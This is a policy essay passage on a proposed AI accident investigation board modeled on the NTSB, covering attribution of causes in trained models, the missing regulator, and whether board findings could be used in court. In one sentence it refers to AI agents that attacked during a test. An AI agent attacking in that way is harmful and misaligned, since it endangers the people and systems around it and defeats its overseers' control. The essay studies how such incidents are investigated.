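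Another objection is that a learned system has no broken part to find, and investigators may never establish which part of its training produced its behaviour. Ablation tests could help, but they require a developer to retrain a model, and they may show only that many parts of the data each contributed a little. The objection is weaker than it looks because a probable cause need not be a broken part. The statement on Tempe listed a person's inattention and several management failings, and the Chernobyl investigators declined to say which flaw set off the explosion. A board could recommend better safeguards for a test without knowing why the agents attacked, but it could say much less about how to train a model that would not attack.

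An accident board's lack of enforcement power matters more for AI than for aviation. When the NTSB finds a fault in an aircraft, it can send recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can order every airline to fix it. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined a law that would supply some of it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The announcement does not mention an accident board, and neither of the bills proposing a board would create a regulator. Without a regulator, a board could send recommendations only to the companies. That could still help, since Uber made most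 of its changes without an order, but Uber had stopped testing and wanted to start again.

A rule that keeps a board's conclusions out of court, like the NTSB's, could hurt victims of an AI incident more than it hurts crash victims. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, so the board's analysis might be the only independent explanation the victims ever see. The usual reply is that engineers would tell the board less if claimants could quote its conclusions, and that claimants can still use the facts. Whether they could under the ROOT CAUSE Act depends on its wording. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability, which leaves a court free to do so. ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, which is considerably broader. If "findings" included facts, a developer might give the board its logs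 and then argue that nobody could sue over what they contained.
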